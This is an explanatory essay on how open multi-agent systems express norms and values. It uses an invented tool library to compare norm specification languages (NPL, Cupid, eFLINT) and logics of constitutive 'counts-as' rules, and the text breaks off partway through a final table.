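# Linking values to norms in open multi-agent systems

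## Open multi-agent systems, norms and values

An open multi-agent system is a community of software agents, built by different people, that may join or leave. Online marketplaces are a common example. Buyers and sellers use programs to search, bid and pay on their behalf, and the marketplace's operator wrote none of those programs. Nobody can build good behaviour into every agent, so the community relies on norms, which are written rules about what members must do, must not do and may do. People usually want those rules to serve values, which are more general standards such as fairness or privacy.

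Computer scientists have worked on norms for software agents since the early 1990s, but they have paid much less attention to how norms relate to values. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, reports on a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One working group found that researchers had mostly studied changes in norms and changes in values separately, and had largely not explored how the two influence each other.

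### A tool library

An invented example is a neighbourhood tool library with a drill, a ladder, a floor sander and some forty other tools, kept in lockers with a scanner beside the doors. Each software agent books, lends and returns tools for its owner, who does the carrying. Maya, who is renovating a flat, subscribes to an agent from a large software company. Omar wrote his own in a weekend. Ruth, a retired joiner, owns the drill and lends it through the library, using an agent that came with her phone.

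The members hold three values: fair access, privacy, and care for the tools. They have agreed on one norm, that a borrower must return a tool within seven days, and on a different kind of rule, that a scan at the locker counts as a return.

### Agents and their principals

In this field, an agent is a program that is situated, reactive, proactive, autonomous and social, the five properties listed in *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems* (2014). A situated program has surroundings it can sense and act on, here the booking system and the lockers. A reactive program responds when those surroundings change, as when somebody cancels and Omar's agent takes the free slot. A proactive program also starts things without a prompt, because it has goals. An autonomous program chooses its own actions within what its owner has asked for, and a social one deals with other agents.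 These properties don't determine how the program works inside, so an agent can be a page of hand-written rules or a large language model with access to a booking account.

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who answers for it. Singh points out in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* that a principal can be a single researcher or a whole laboratory. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) compare the arrangement to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing. The owner bears the consequences if the filing breaks the regulations, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. In the same way, the library's norms bind Maya. If the drill comes back late, she loses her borrowing rights, whatever her software did.

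For this to work, the library has to know which member each agent belongs to. Andrighetto and colleagues treat identification as a precondition of regulation because without it a community has no legitimate basis for deciding who has obeyed the norms. A login account for each member is usually enough inside the software, but tying the account to a real person is harder.

### What openness rules out

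Researchers use the word "open" in two ways. For some it is about coming and going. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, defines an open system as one that agents may enter and leave at any time, without necessarily telling the others. Nearly all the work it covers assumed the opposite, a fixed set of agents that all start together. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, leave entry and exit out of their definition and hand them to a separate membership procedure. They give three marks of openness instead:

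- the internal design of the members is not public;
- the members do not necessarily share a measure of what is good for the whole group;
- nobody can predict the members' behaviour in advance.

An open multi-agent system has agents that are built and owned by different parties, can join or leave, and cannot be inspected internally. The last two properties go together in practice, because a system that admits new agents also admits unfamiliar programs.

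This limits what the community can regulate, because a rule is only useful if somebody can tell whether a member has kept it. If the library had a rule that no agent may intend to hoard tools, it could not check compliance, since Maya's agent belongs to a company that does not publish its code and Omar can rewrite his whenever he likes. The library could check a rule that borrowers must return tools within seven days with only a clock and a record of scans. Artikis and Sergot therefore write their rules purely in terms of behaviour that an outsider can observe.

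The worked example is NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods. Its rules let a merchant quote any price. The merchant agent's designers may have told it never to quote below cost, but that restriction is private and not part of the protocol. A member can therefore fail to conform by accident or on purpose, and the community often cannot tell which.

Singh reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, using the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a project for sharing underwater vehicles, buoys and sensors among research institutions, with initial funding for thirty years. Nearly all the technology in use at the start would be obsolete before the end, so a definition of correct behaviour would last longer if it relied on norms about how participants treat one another rather than on any particular program. He also argues that, as a matter of principle, a community has no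 business restricting private behaviour that does not affect anybody else. That seems right for a tool library too, where the other members would have little claim to know how Maya's agent plans her week, even if they could inspect it.

A community can set conditions for admission and exit, as *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) notes. It might ask a new agent to pass a test, but a test only shows how the agent behaved at the time, and its owner can change the program afterwards. The same paper describes a difficulty for the new agent, which has to find the community's norms and reason about them, and may already belong to other organisations with inconsistent norms.

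This is the practical argument for a norm specification language, a formal language in which a community writes its norms so that a program can apply them. The institution consists of the norms and the software that records what has happened under them. In the library, these are the rulebook and the log of bookings and scans.

### Norms

There is no agreed definition of a norm. The opening chapter of Andrighetto and colleagues calls complete consensus impossible because so many disciplines use the word, and it uses three definitions of a normative system. Some features recur: a norm guides behaviour within a group, it usually has the form of a rule with a condition and an effect, and members can break it. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, describes a norm as a legitimate expectation of one party towards another, which makes it stronger than a convention.

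Andrighetto and colleagues argue that the concept of a norm would no longer make sense if violation were impossible in every conceivable way. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* goes further and treats room for deviation as one source of a norm's power. The duty to hold a train ticket is plainly a norm where passengers can board without one and risk a fine. A metro barrier comes closer to removing that choice, although people do climb over barriers.

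Some norms come from an authority, like the library's seven-day limit. Others grow out of shared habits and expectations, as would happen if borrowers got used to cleaning the sander before returning it, though nobody had proposed it. This difference matters in practice for an open system, because a newly arrived program can read a written norm but would have to guess at a habit.

A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something. The seven-day rule is an obligation. The library could also forbid lending tools to non-members, or permit extending a loan when nobody is waiting. A complete regulative norm also specifies whom it addresses and in what circumstances it applies, and a formal language has to state both explicitly.

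A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another in a given context. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the examples of raising a hand, which counts as making a bid at an auction, and banging a table with a wooden mallet, which counts as closing a meeting. Banging the table closes the meeting only if the person with the mallet has the power to close it. Constitutive norms create institutional facts, which hold only because of those norms. For example, coins of gold or copper once counted as money, later certain people's promissory notes did too, and most money today is data in a computer.

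In the library, "returned" is an institutional fact. When the scanner registers a tag, the log shows a return because of the counts-as rule. The log would look the same if the drill had a burnt-out motor, or if the tag had come loose and was lying in the locker by itself. The seven-day norm depends on the counts-as rule, since without it "return" would have no meaning that software could check. Boella and van der Torre (2004) also use constitutive norms to regulate how the normative system itself may change. For example, a show of hands at the members' meeting might count as an amendment to the rulebook.

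### Values

A value is a general standard, such as fairness or privacy, by which people or agents judge states and actions better or worse. The usual reference is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, draws six features of values out of several decades of earlier work:

1. Values are beliefs with a close tie to feeling. People who prize independence get upset when something threatens it.
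2. They refer to desirable goals.
3. They go beyond specific actions and situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. Norms and attitudes usually concern particular actions, objects or situations.
4. They serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events.
5. People rank them by importance, and the ranked set forms a system.
6. What guides action is the relative importance of all the values that bear on it. Going to church might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at some cost to pleasure, self-direction and stimulation.

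Feature three is the main feature that separates values from norms, and survey research illustrates it. Schwartz describes a four-item questionnaire on materialist values that included the item "fighting rising prices". When researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially. The jobs wording produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices wording produced more when inflation was high. Responses to an item tied to a situation reflect the situation as well as the value, and one would expect the same of a norm. A seven-day loan period may be fair in winter but far too long in April, when many people on the street are building decks, even though nobody's idea of fairness has changed.

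The fifth feature is the basis for a value system, which is a set of values with the relative importance that an agent or a community gives them. Ruth puts care for the tools first, since the drill is hers, and Omar puts privacy first, so they can share all three of the library's values and still disagree about most bookings. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Understanding values* that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value and harm another. This makes it harder to write down a community's values, because members may not know how they rank them until a conflict comes up.

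Schwartz's theory describes human values, and studies in more than 65 countries support its distinctions between kinds of value. Not all of it applies to software. A booking agent can compare the fairness of two bookings without the first feature, the tie to feeling. A program does have to represent the standards and their ranking, and more than one formal model can do this.

### How a norm and its value come apart

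Promoting a value means making things better with respect to it, and demoting it means making them worse. Communities generally adopt norms in the hope of promoting some value. The seven-day limit, for example, is meant to promote fair access. But the Dagstuhl working group on norms and values observed that an action can comply with a norm but go against a value, or agree with a value but violate a norm.

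Every seventh day, Maya's agent has the drill scanned at the locker and books it again a second later. She has never broken the norm, but Omar has not had the drill since March. If Omar keeps the ladder for an eighth day while nobody else wants it, he breaks the norm without making access less fair.

The library could redraft its norm to forbid a second booking within a week of the first, but Maya's agent might then book in her partner's name. Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen, whose talk De Vos and colleagues summarise, believed for many years that norms were the right technology for capturing what people require of open multi-agent systems. They have since concluded that norms are precise but brittle, hard to write and even harder to maintain.

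Agents need norms as well as values, because Omar's agent cannot work out from "fair access" alone which booking to make. Fair access could mean first come, first served, the same number of hours for everybody, or priority for whoever has waited longest, and each reading leads to a different booking. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, warns that in an open system one cannot assume that all agents follow the same ethical code. With values alone, each agent would be free to adopt the reading that suited its owner, and the other members would have no common test by which to object.

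Values can also conflict with each other. A public waiting list with names on it lets everyone check that nobody has jumped the queue, but it also lets everyone see who is borrowing what. Fair access is a reason to publish the list, privacy is a reason not to, and neither value settles the question. Norms do settle such questions, at least for the time being, which is presumably what Chopra and Singh (2018) mean in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* when they write that norms provide "an operational basis for agent decision making". Padget and Verhagen would also keep norms, but they want values to inform how people write and maintain them. They concede that this does not solve the whole problem.

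Another group at the Dagstuhl seminar worked through a case where an agent would need both norms and values. In the scenario, Utrecht University promotes sustainability by requiring its staff to take the train to any city less than 700 km away. A researcher has agreed to meet a colleague on a Sunday evening and share a taxi from the station, but her train is running late and the taxi firm closes at eight. An agent with only the 700 km rule can reject a flight at once but cannot weigh the rule against the missed meeting. If the agent had only the value of sustainability, it could do that weighing, but the university would have no fixed rule to hold the researcher to.

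## Regulative norms: how a language states what is obliged, forbidden and permitted

The tool library's seven-day return norm is clear enough to its members, but a program could not apply it because it omits when the seven days begin, who can complain about a late return and what happens then. Norm specification languages have a fixed place for most of these details, though which ones can vary between languages.

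### The parts of a norm

Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, give a typical list of parts. A norm has an addressee, a condition that activates it, a condition that ends it, a state that it regulates, rewards, punishments, and a "deontic concept", meaning the choice between obligation, permission and prohibition. Other languages add a deadline, and a second party to whom the addressee owes the duty. For a loan of Ruth's drill, the parts might look like this:

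| Part | In the return norm |
| --- | --- |
| Addressee | whoever borrowed the drill |
| Second party | Ruth, who owns it |
| Mode | obligation |
| Content | the drill is back |
| Activation | a scan as the drill leaves its locker |
| Deadline | seven days after that scan |
| Consequence of violation | loss of borrowing rights |

García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, point out that a community cannot punish anyone for failing to act unless it has set a deadline for the action. Without the seven-day limit, Maya could keep the drill for a year without breaking her obligation to return it. A prohibition doesn't need a deadline, because a single forbidden act breaks it.

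A norm can regulate an action or a state of affairs. In one language that García-Camino and colleagues analyse, a norm can forbid Tom to smoke or forbid him to bring it about that the air is polluted. The second norm would also cover a bonfire. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) also covers norms about patterns of behaviour over time. The return norm fits most naturally here, since collecting a drill and having one at home are both allowed, and only a certain sequence of events breaks the norm. Alechina and colleagues also point out that the more a language can express, the more computation it takes to check how a set of norms will affect a system.

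### The life cycle of an obligation

The norm is general, but each loan produces an obligation of its own. Suppose that Maya has booked the drill.

1. While the drill is still in its locker, the norm is inactive as far as Maya is concerned. She has a booking but owes nothing.
2. On Monday at ten she scans the drill out. This meets the activation condition, and she now has an active obligation to return the drill by ten the following Monday.
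3. If the log shows a return before then, she has fulfilled the obligation.
4. If the deadline comes first, she has violated it. Nothing has to happen at the locker for this, so the program needs a clock as well as a log.
5. If Ruth withdraws the drill from the library on Thursday and fetches it from Maya's flat, the obligation expires. Maya never scanned the drill in, but she has done nothing wrong.

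The Normative Programming Language, or NPL, follows this sequence closely. It is part of JaCaMo, a platform for building multi-agent systems. moise-lang's *NPL*, the public code repository for the language, gives an obligation four parts: who must act, while what condition holds, what they must bring about, and by when. A separate sanction rule can follow. In NPL the return norm could be:

```
norm return_tool
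   :  lent(Loan, Member, Tool)
   -> obligation(Member, listed(Tool), returned(Loan), `7 days`)
      if unfulfilled: late(Member).

sanction-rule late(Member)
   :  not emergency(Member)
   -> sanction(Member, suspend_borrowing).
```

Words with a capital letter are variables. When the log shows that the library has lent a member a tool, the NPL interpreter creates an obligation for that member. The obligation lasts only while the library lists the tool. `Loan` is a number that identifies one loan. Without it, a return in March would also discharge the obligation from a loan of the same drill in May. The deadline can be a condition, such as "before the room is full", instead of a period.

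If the library stops listing the drill, NPL moves the obligation to a final state called "inactive". This state corresponds to expiry in step 5, though its name can suggest the waiting period in step 1.

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) added the sanction rule to NPL in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. Earlier versions of NPL expressed a sanction as another obligation, such as someone's duty to collect a fine. The new rule only records that Maya should lose her borrowing rights, and some agent still has to act on that record.

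"Unfulfilled" is a final state in NPL as well. On the eighth day Maya still has the drill, but her obligation under this norm is over. The library would need another norm, triggered by the violation, to oblige her to return the overdue drill. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier framework, by López y López and others, that includes such secondary norms.

### Rules that update a record

García-Camino and colleagues treat obligations as entries in a shared record of facts. They designed their language for electronic institutions, which are regulated settings, such as auctions, where agents interact by sending messages. Agents add their attempted messages to the record, and a program applies the institution's rules until nothing more changes. The agents then see the new record and send more messages.

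Each rule has conditions on the left and changes on the right. A rule for the start of a loan might be:

```
utt(desk, w1, inform(A, borrower, L, librarian, collected(Tool), T0))
  ⇝ add(obl(desk, w2, inform(A, borrower, L, librarian, returned(Tool), T))),
    add(T < T0 + 7)
```

`utt` marks a message that the institution has accepted, and `obl` marks one that somebody must send. `desk` is the part of the institution where the exchange takes place, and `w1` and `w2` are points in its procedure. The rule means that if borrower A reports collecting a tool at time T0, A must report returning it at some time T, less than seven days after T0. The rule requires a report because messages are the only actions in an electronic institution.

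The deadline is a separate entry, so a rule can change it while the loan is running. One published example extends deadlines by deleting the old limit and adding a new one, as the library would need to do if it let Omar keep the ladder for an extra week. In another example, a rule takes €20 from any agent that has missed a deadline and pays it to the institution. The rule also records the fine and checks that no such record exists before charging, because otherwise the program would keep fining the same agent. The obligation stays in the record after the fine.

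The designers deliberately gave `obl`, `per` (permitted) and `prh` (prohibited) no built-in meaning. For example, the institution's author writes a rule that removes a debt from the record when somebody pays it, but writes no such rule for an obligation to keep quiet, which should outlast the first moment of silence. An earlier paper by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, *Norm-Oriented Programming Language for Electronic Institutions*, describes the result as a "machine language" for norms, on which others could build more convenient languages. This freedom is useful to a researcher comparing theories of obligation, but for a tool library it mostly means more rules to write and more chances for two of them to interact in unintended ways.

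### Duties between two parties

NPL has no separate place for the person to whom Maya owes the drill. In *Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh gives every norm the form Norm(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent). The object is the other party, the context is the organisation within which the norm holds, and the antecedent is the condition under which the consequent applies. The return norm becomes a commitment from Maya to Ruth, in the context of the library, that if Maya collects the drill she will return it within seven days.

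Commitment is one of five types of norm. In a commitment, a prohibition or a sanction, the subject carries a liability and the object gains a privilege. In an authorisation or a power, the subject gains the privilege and the object carries the liability. If Ruth authorises Maya to use the drill, for example, Maya has the privilege. A power is, roughly, the ability to change what other people owe. Singh (2015), in *Norms for Governance*, treats the direction of a norm as crucial for accountability. In the library, direction determines who can complain when Maya returns the drill late. Ruth can complain if Maya owed the return to her, and Omar can if Maya owed it to him as the next person on the waiting list.

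Cupid, a language from Singh's research group, states commitments in a form that a program can check against a database of messages. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, use it for a sale in which a merchant quotes a price, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to deliver. The same pattern fits a loan, with days as the unit:

```
commitment ReturnTool Borrower to Owner
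  create book
  detach collect[, book + 2]
  discharge return[, collect + 7]
```

Booking creates the commitment. Collecting the tool within two days "detaches" it, so the borrower's duty to return the tool no longer depends on any condition. If the borrower doesn't collect the tool in that time, the commitment expires. If the borrower collects it but doesn't return it in time, the commitment is violated. "Expired" is narrower in Cupid than in step 5 above, because it covers only a trigger that missed its own deadline.

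King and colleagues also address how parties that keep separate records can disagree about the state of a commitment. In their example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until delivery. The customer concludes that the merchant must now ship the goods, but the merchant has seen no payment and does not know that the time limit for shipping has started. Their method works out which messages someone must forward, and to whom, so that the two records can agree again. The tool library avoids most of this problem by having one scanner and one log.

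eFLINT, developed at the University of Amsterdam for laws, contracts and regulations, also names both parties. Like Singh, its designers draw on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who paired each duty with a claim that somebody else holds. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, review eleven software systems that use it, and a 2026 revision of their paper defines its fourth version. In eFLINT the return norm could be:

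```
Fact member
Fact owner
Fact tool
Fact overdue Identified by member * tool

Duty return-duty Holder member Claimant owner
  Related to tool
  Violated when overdue(member, tool)

Act collect Actor member Related to owner, tool
  Holds when member
  Creates return-duty(member, owner, tool)

Act give-back Actor member Related to owner, tool
  Holds when return-duty(member, owner, tool)
  Terminates return-duty(member, owner, tool)
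```

This version leaves out the seven days because eFLINT has no clocks yet. The library's booking software would have to count the days and notify the eFLINT program when a loan is overdue. This is inconvenient for a fixed period, but it suits legal phrases such as "undue delay", which the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, deliberately leaves open. A hospital consortium and a tool library could share the same duty but define the delay differently.

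A duty in eFLINT is a fact that stays true until an act terminates it. So on the eighth day Maya is in violation and still owes the drill, which is closer to what most people would expect of a loan than the result in NPL.

eFLINT also has the most substantial practical use described in the review. A Dutch data exchange released in October 2025 runs on it, checking transactions against parts of the GDPR and the exchange's own rules. In April 2026 the specification had 1,543 lines, and the most complex of four sample scenarios took about 3.7 seconds to evaluate. This is good evidence that a norm language can handle a real rulebook. It is weaker evidence about open communities of agents, since checking data transactions is a narrower job than governing everything that members do.

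The table compares what the four languages can state. "Institution rules" are those of García-Camino and colleagues.

| | Institution rules | NPL | Cupid | eFLINT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second party | receiver of the message | no separate place | creditor | claimant |
| Start | any condition on the record | any condition on the facts | one event creates the commitment, another triggers it | usually an act that creates the duty |
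| Deadline | limit on a time variable | period or condition | time window for an event | fact supplied from outside |
| End without fault | rule that deletes the obligation | "while" condition fails | trigger misses its deadline | act that terminates the duty |
| After a missed deadline | obligation stays until a rule deletes it | obligation ends as unfulfilled | commitment is in violation | duty stays, in violation |
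| Prohibition | its own kind of fact | keyword in the newer version | a separate type in Singh's scheme | absence of permission |
| Permission | its own kind of fact | keyword in the newer version | authorisation in Singh's scheme | act whose conditions hold |

### Two kinds of permission

Permission, in the last row of the table, is defined in different ways. Logicians distinguish weak permission, where no norm forbids an action, from strong permission, where a norm expressly allows it. The original NPL had only weak permission, so anything the norms didn't mention was permitted.

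Weak permission cannot create an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the library forbids members to lend tools to non-members, but everyone agrees that Ruth should be able to lend her own drill to her nephew, who is not a member. Under weak permission, the library can allow this only by rewriting the prohibition. With strong permission, it can add a norm that owners may lend their own tools to anybody, and give that norm priority over the prohibition.

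A strong permission also affects later rules. If the members vote to stop all loans in August, a weak permission to lend in August disappears, but Ruth's express permission stays in the rulebook, and somebody has to decide whether it still applies.

A written permission does not automatically override anything. In one rule from García-Camino and colleagues, the institution accepts a message only if a permission covers it and no prohibition does. They intend this rule for cases where everyone has a permission and one agent has lost it, perhaps as a punishment. Under that rule, Ruth's nephew would go without the drill, because the prohibition would override her permission.

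Norm languages also differ in how they treat actions that no norm mentions. Artikis and colleagues assume that whatever the norms do not permit is forbidden. García-Camino and colleagues prefer this to a language that treats permission as the absence of a commitment, because such a language would allow risky actions that nobody had foreseen, which is a real worry in an open system. But they also argue against blocking every action that lacks a permission, since some of these actions may have benefits that outweigh the penalty and that the designers did not foresee. One way to reconcile the two positions is to forbid unlisted actions without making them impossible, so that an agent can still take one and accept the penalty.

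eFLINT uses both defaults. An institutional act, such as placing a bid, needs a rule that makes it permissible. A physical act, such as raising a hand, is permissible unless it amounts to a forbidden institutional act. If an agent does perform a forbidden act, the act still takes effect and the program reports a violation.

### Conflicts and exceptions

Norms can conflict. Suppose the library forbids anyone to use the lockers on Monday, because an electrician is working on them, and Maya's drill is due back that day. She then has an obligation and a prohibition with the same content. García-Camino and colleagues offer three ways to handle such a case in their language. By default, the prohibition prevails and the program ignores her attempt to return the drill. An extra rule can instead let the obligation prevail, or flag the conflict for the institution to resolve. In *From Organisation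 Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations*, Hübner, Boissier and Bordini assume that NPL norms are already consistent, so the people who write the norms have to deal with conflicts themselves.

Many conflicts are exceptions that somebody forgot to write down. The simplest repair is to put the exception inside the norm. López y López and others give every norm a list of exceptions beside its context, and the punishment follows only if the context holds, no exception does, and the addressee has not achieved the goal. The effect of an exception depends on where it is placed. In the NPL example above, "not emergency" is a condition on the sanction, so a member who spends the week in hospital keeps her borrowing rights but still has a violation in the log. If the same words were in the norm's activation condition, the obligation would not apply to a member who was already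 in an emergency when she collected the tool, so she could not violate it.

Exceptions inside norms become hard to manage as they multiply, because each new one means editing an old rule. Defeasible rules avoid this. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion only if no applicable rule of equal or higher priority supports the opposite. The library might have three:

```
r1: seven days have passed                     ⇒ must return the tool
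r2: borrower has extended, nobody is waiting   ⇒ need not return it yet
r3: the owner has asked for the tool           ⇒ must return the tool

priorities: r2 over r1, r3 over r2
```

Omar has had the drill for seven days, has extended the loan, and nobody is waiting for it. Rules r1 and r2 both apply, but r2 has priority, so he may keep the drill. If Ruth then asks for it back, r3 also applies and defeats r2, so he must return it. The library could add r3 years after the other rules without changing their wording. If the library forgot to rank r3 against r2, neither conclusion would follow in a standard defeasible logic, and the members would have to decide.

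The ranking of norms needs a justification, and Van Binsbergen and colleagues mention the authority of a norm's issuer, the precedence of its source document, and how specific it is. A rule about borrowed ladders would normally override one about borrowed tools because it is more specific. These criteria can also conflict, as when a general law contradicts a detailed club rule, so a community may still have to rank the criteria.

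LegalRuleML, a format for exchanging legal rules, draws on defeasible logic. eFLINT has no explicit priorities, which its designers consider a limitation. Instead, it has an implicit order in which prohibitions take precedence over permissions, and powers take precedence over prohibitions in the sense that a forbidden act still takes effect.

Exceptions can also be circular. One library rule might let the waiting list decide who gets a tool unless the owner's wishes decide, while another lets the owner's wishes decide unless the waiting list does. Either answer is consistent. For years the main eFLINT interpreter picked one answer in such cases, and users could not predict which. A newer version uses Clingo, a general-purpose logic solver, to list every consistent outcome. The library's two rules would produce two outcomes, and a rule that applied only when it did not apply would produce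 none. In both cases the rules' author can see the problem before Maya and Omar both come to collect the drill.

### The reason behind the norm

The members adopted the seven-day limit to promote fair access, but fairness does not appear in any of the versions above. Neither the four languages nor the list by Viana and colleagues includes a part for the value that a norm is meant to serve.

Some parts come close to recording why a norm exists. The template by López y López and others includes a norm's beneficiaries, who could be the members on the waiting list, and its "normative goals". However, these goals are what the addressee must achieve, here returning the drill to its locker, rather than what the community hopes to gain from it. Singh's second party identifies who can demand the drill's return, but not why anyone should want it.

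FLINT, the notation for legal experts from which eFLINT developed, links its entries to passages in the original law or contract, where a reader may find the purpose of the rule explained. The program does not use that explanation when it checks whether somebody has complied. The Dutch data exchange checks the purposes for which companies process data, not the purposes of the rules themselves.

An author could add the reason as a comment in the code, which the interpreter would skip, or as an extra fact such as `serves(return_tool, fair_access)`. The fact would have no effect until somebody wrote rules that used it, and those rules would need to specify what counts as fair access. Until then, Maya's weekly rebooking complies with the norm in all four languages.

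## Constitutive norms: how a language states what counts as what

Every version of the return norm so far relies on a constitutive norm, because a scanner can detect a tag but not a return. Most formal work on constitutive norms starts from the pattern "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle proposed in 1969. In the tool library, X is the scan of a tag at the lockers, Y is a return, and C is the library with its rulebook. The context matters because the same scan could count as a sale in a hardware shop.

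Searle contrasted constitutive rules with rules that only regulate. Table manners regulate eating, which people did before manners existed, while the rules of chess make checkmate possible. *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals* (Grossi and Jones, 2013) uses a chess position to distinguish brute facts from institutional facts. The square each piece stands on is what Searle called a brute fact. The position is checkmate only because of the rules, so checkmate is an institutional fact.

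### What follows from a counts-as statement

A program that reads counts-as rules needs to know what else it may conclude from them. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published the first logic for this in 1996. Three of its principles, applied to the library, are:

- if a scan counts as a return and also as the end of a booking, it counts as both together;
- if a scan counts as a return, and so does handing the tool to its owner, then doing either counts as a return;
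- if a scan counts as a return, and a return counts as making the tool available, then a scan counts as making the tool available.

Jones and Sergot also separate what an institution recognises from what is true. Writing D for "the institution recognises that", their logic gets from Maya's scan to a recognised return in three steps:

1. The institution recognises anything on the left of a counts-as rule when it happens. Maya has scanned the drill, so D(scan).
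2. Every counts-as rule is also a constraint of the institution, so D(if scan, then return).
3. If the institution recognises an if-then statement and its condition, it recognises the conclusion, so D(return).

The logic has no step that removes the D, so the library can recognise a return while the drill is in Maya's flat and only its tag is in the locker.

These steps do not allow exceptions. Gelati and others objected that raising a hand at an auction may count as a bid, but not if the person is scratching their head. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the rule for bids does not imply a separate rule for people who raise a hand and scratch their head. But such a person has still raised a hand, so it follows from the three steps that they have bid.

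Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, allow exceptions by ranking the rules. They model an institution as if it were an agent, with regulative norms as its goals and constitutive norms as its beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, the one with higher priority prevails, so the library could add a higher-priority rule that scanning a loose tag does not count as a return. They allow chains but reject the principle that everything counts as itself. A scan is a physical event and a return is a category in the rulebook, so they see no sense in a scan counting as a scan.

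Grossi takes counts-as to be a kind of classification, which makes it closer to a definition. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, in *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, distinguish three readings of the phrase, and the survey by Grossi and Jones lists four:

- **Classification:** within the context, every X is a Y.
- **Proper classification:** every X is a Y within the context, but not everywhere. A folding table might be a tool in the library and furniture elsewhere.
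- **Ascription:** the rule also introduces Y as a new concept.
- **Constitution:** "if X then Y" is one of the listed rules that define the context.

The choice of reading affects which conclusions follow. Suppose the rulebook contains only "a scan is a return" and "a return makes the tool available". It follows by classification that every scan in the library makes a tool available. But "a scan makes the tool available" is not a constitutive rule of the library, because the rulebook does not contain it.

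The table compares four of these accounts.

| | Jones and Sergot | Boella and van der Torre | Classification | Proper classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X counts as X | no | no | yes | no |
| Rules form chains | yes | yes | yes | only in a weaker form |
| A rule for X implies a rule for X in special circumstances | no | yes, unless a stronger rule conflicts | yes | no |
| A later rule can create an exception | no | yes, by priority | no, the definition has to change | no, the definition has to change |

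Chains can fail under proper classification because the conclusion, which joins the first term to the last, may be true everywhere even though neither link is. The conclusion then does not depend on the context.

An open community probably needs exceptions to its rules, since agents built by strangers will eventually produce a case that a rule's author did not foresee. Grossi and Jones, adapting examples from Governatori and Rotolo, give a rule that an officer's declaration makes a couple married and a stronger rule that it does not if the couple have threatened to kill the officer. Because the exception is a separate rule, the definition of a wedding does not have to list every such circumstance.

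### Institutional power

Constitutive norms give people abilities they would not otherwise have. Institutional power is the ability to change a community's record by an act that counts as something else. When the librarian enters a tool's number in a certain form, this counts as withdrawing the tool. If Omar enters the same number, nothing changes, because the rule applies only to librarians.

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, build this dependence on roles into their logic and separate counts-as from causation. The tag causes a signal in the scanner, and the signal causes an entry in the log, but the entry counts as a return rather than physically causing one.

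Power is different from permission. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin wrote that failure to comply with a constitutive rule leads to nullity, not to punishment. Sileno observes in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that software generally doesn't distinguish power from permission, so a user without permission to do something is unable to do it.

When the library restricts extensions, it has to choose between withholding permission and withholding power. Suppose Omar tries to extend his loan of the ladder while Maya is waiting for it. If he lacks permission, the extension still takes effect and the log records a violation, so Maya waits another week and Omar receives a penalty. If he lacks the power, which Maya would presumably prefer, his request changes nothing and the ladder is still due on the original day.

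Jones and Sergot point out that influencing someone who holds a power does not give a person that power. If somebody persuades a registrar to marry a couple, the couple are married, but the persuader had no power to marry them. This is one reason their logic does not extend a counts-as rule to every special case of X. If it did, "Ruth's nephew gets the librarian to withdraw the drill" would count as withdrawing the drill, since it includes the librarian's act, and the nephew would appear to have a librarian's power.

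Some powers allow their holders to change the rules. In an example from King, Dignum and Jonker, a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white, and parliament then repeals the monarch's power to enact laws, with effect from an earlier date, which invalidates the fence law too. Similarly, a library that backdated the removal of a librarian's powers would have to reconsider every tool he had withdrawn since the effective date.

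### Situated Artificial Institutions

Situated Artificial Institutions (SAI) is a model with its own language for constitutive rules. In *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019), a rule states that x counts as y when event t has happened and while condition m holds. The x can be an agent, an event or a state of the environment, and y is a status of the matching kind. Either t or m can be left out.

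Norms in SAI refer only to statuses and never to scanners or tags. The library's rules for the drill could be:

```
1: Person                count-as drill_borrower
     while last_out(drill, Person) & member(Person)
2: scan_in(drill)        count-as return(drill)
3: scanned_out(drill)    count-as on_loan(drill)
4: week_since_out(drill) count-as overdue(drill)

norm for drill_borrower
   starts when:     on_loan(drill)
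   must stay true:  not overdue(drill)
   ends with:       return(drill)
```

The norm's layout is simplified. The full version also has a condition for repairing a violation and a time limit for the repair.

Maya scans the drill out on Monday at ten and brings it back on Thursday evening. The program works through each change in the same order, from the environment to the statuses and from the statuses to the norm:

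| | Environment | Statuses | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | the drill is in its locker | none | none |
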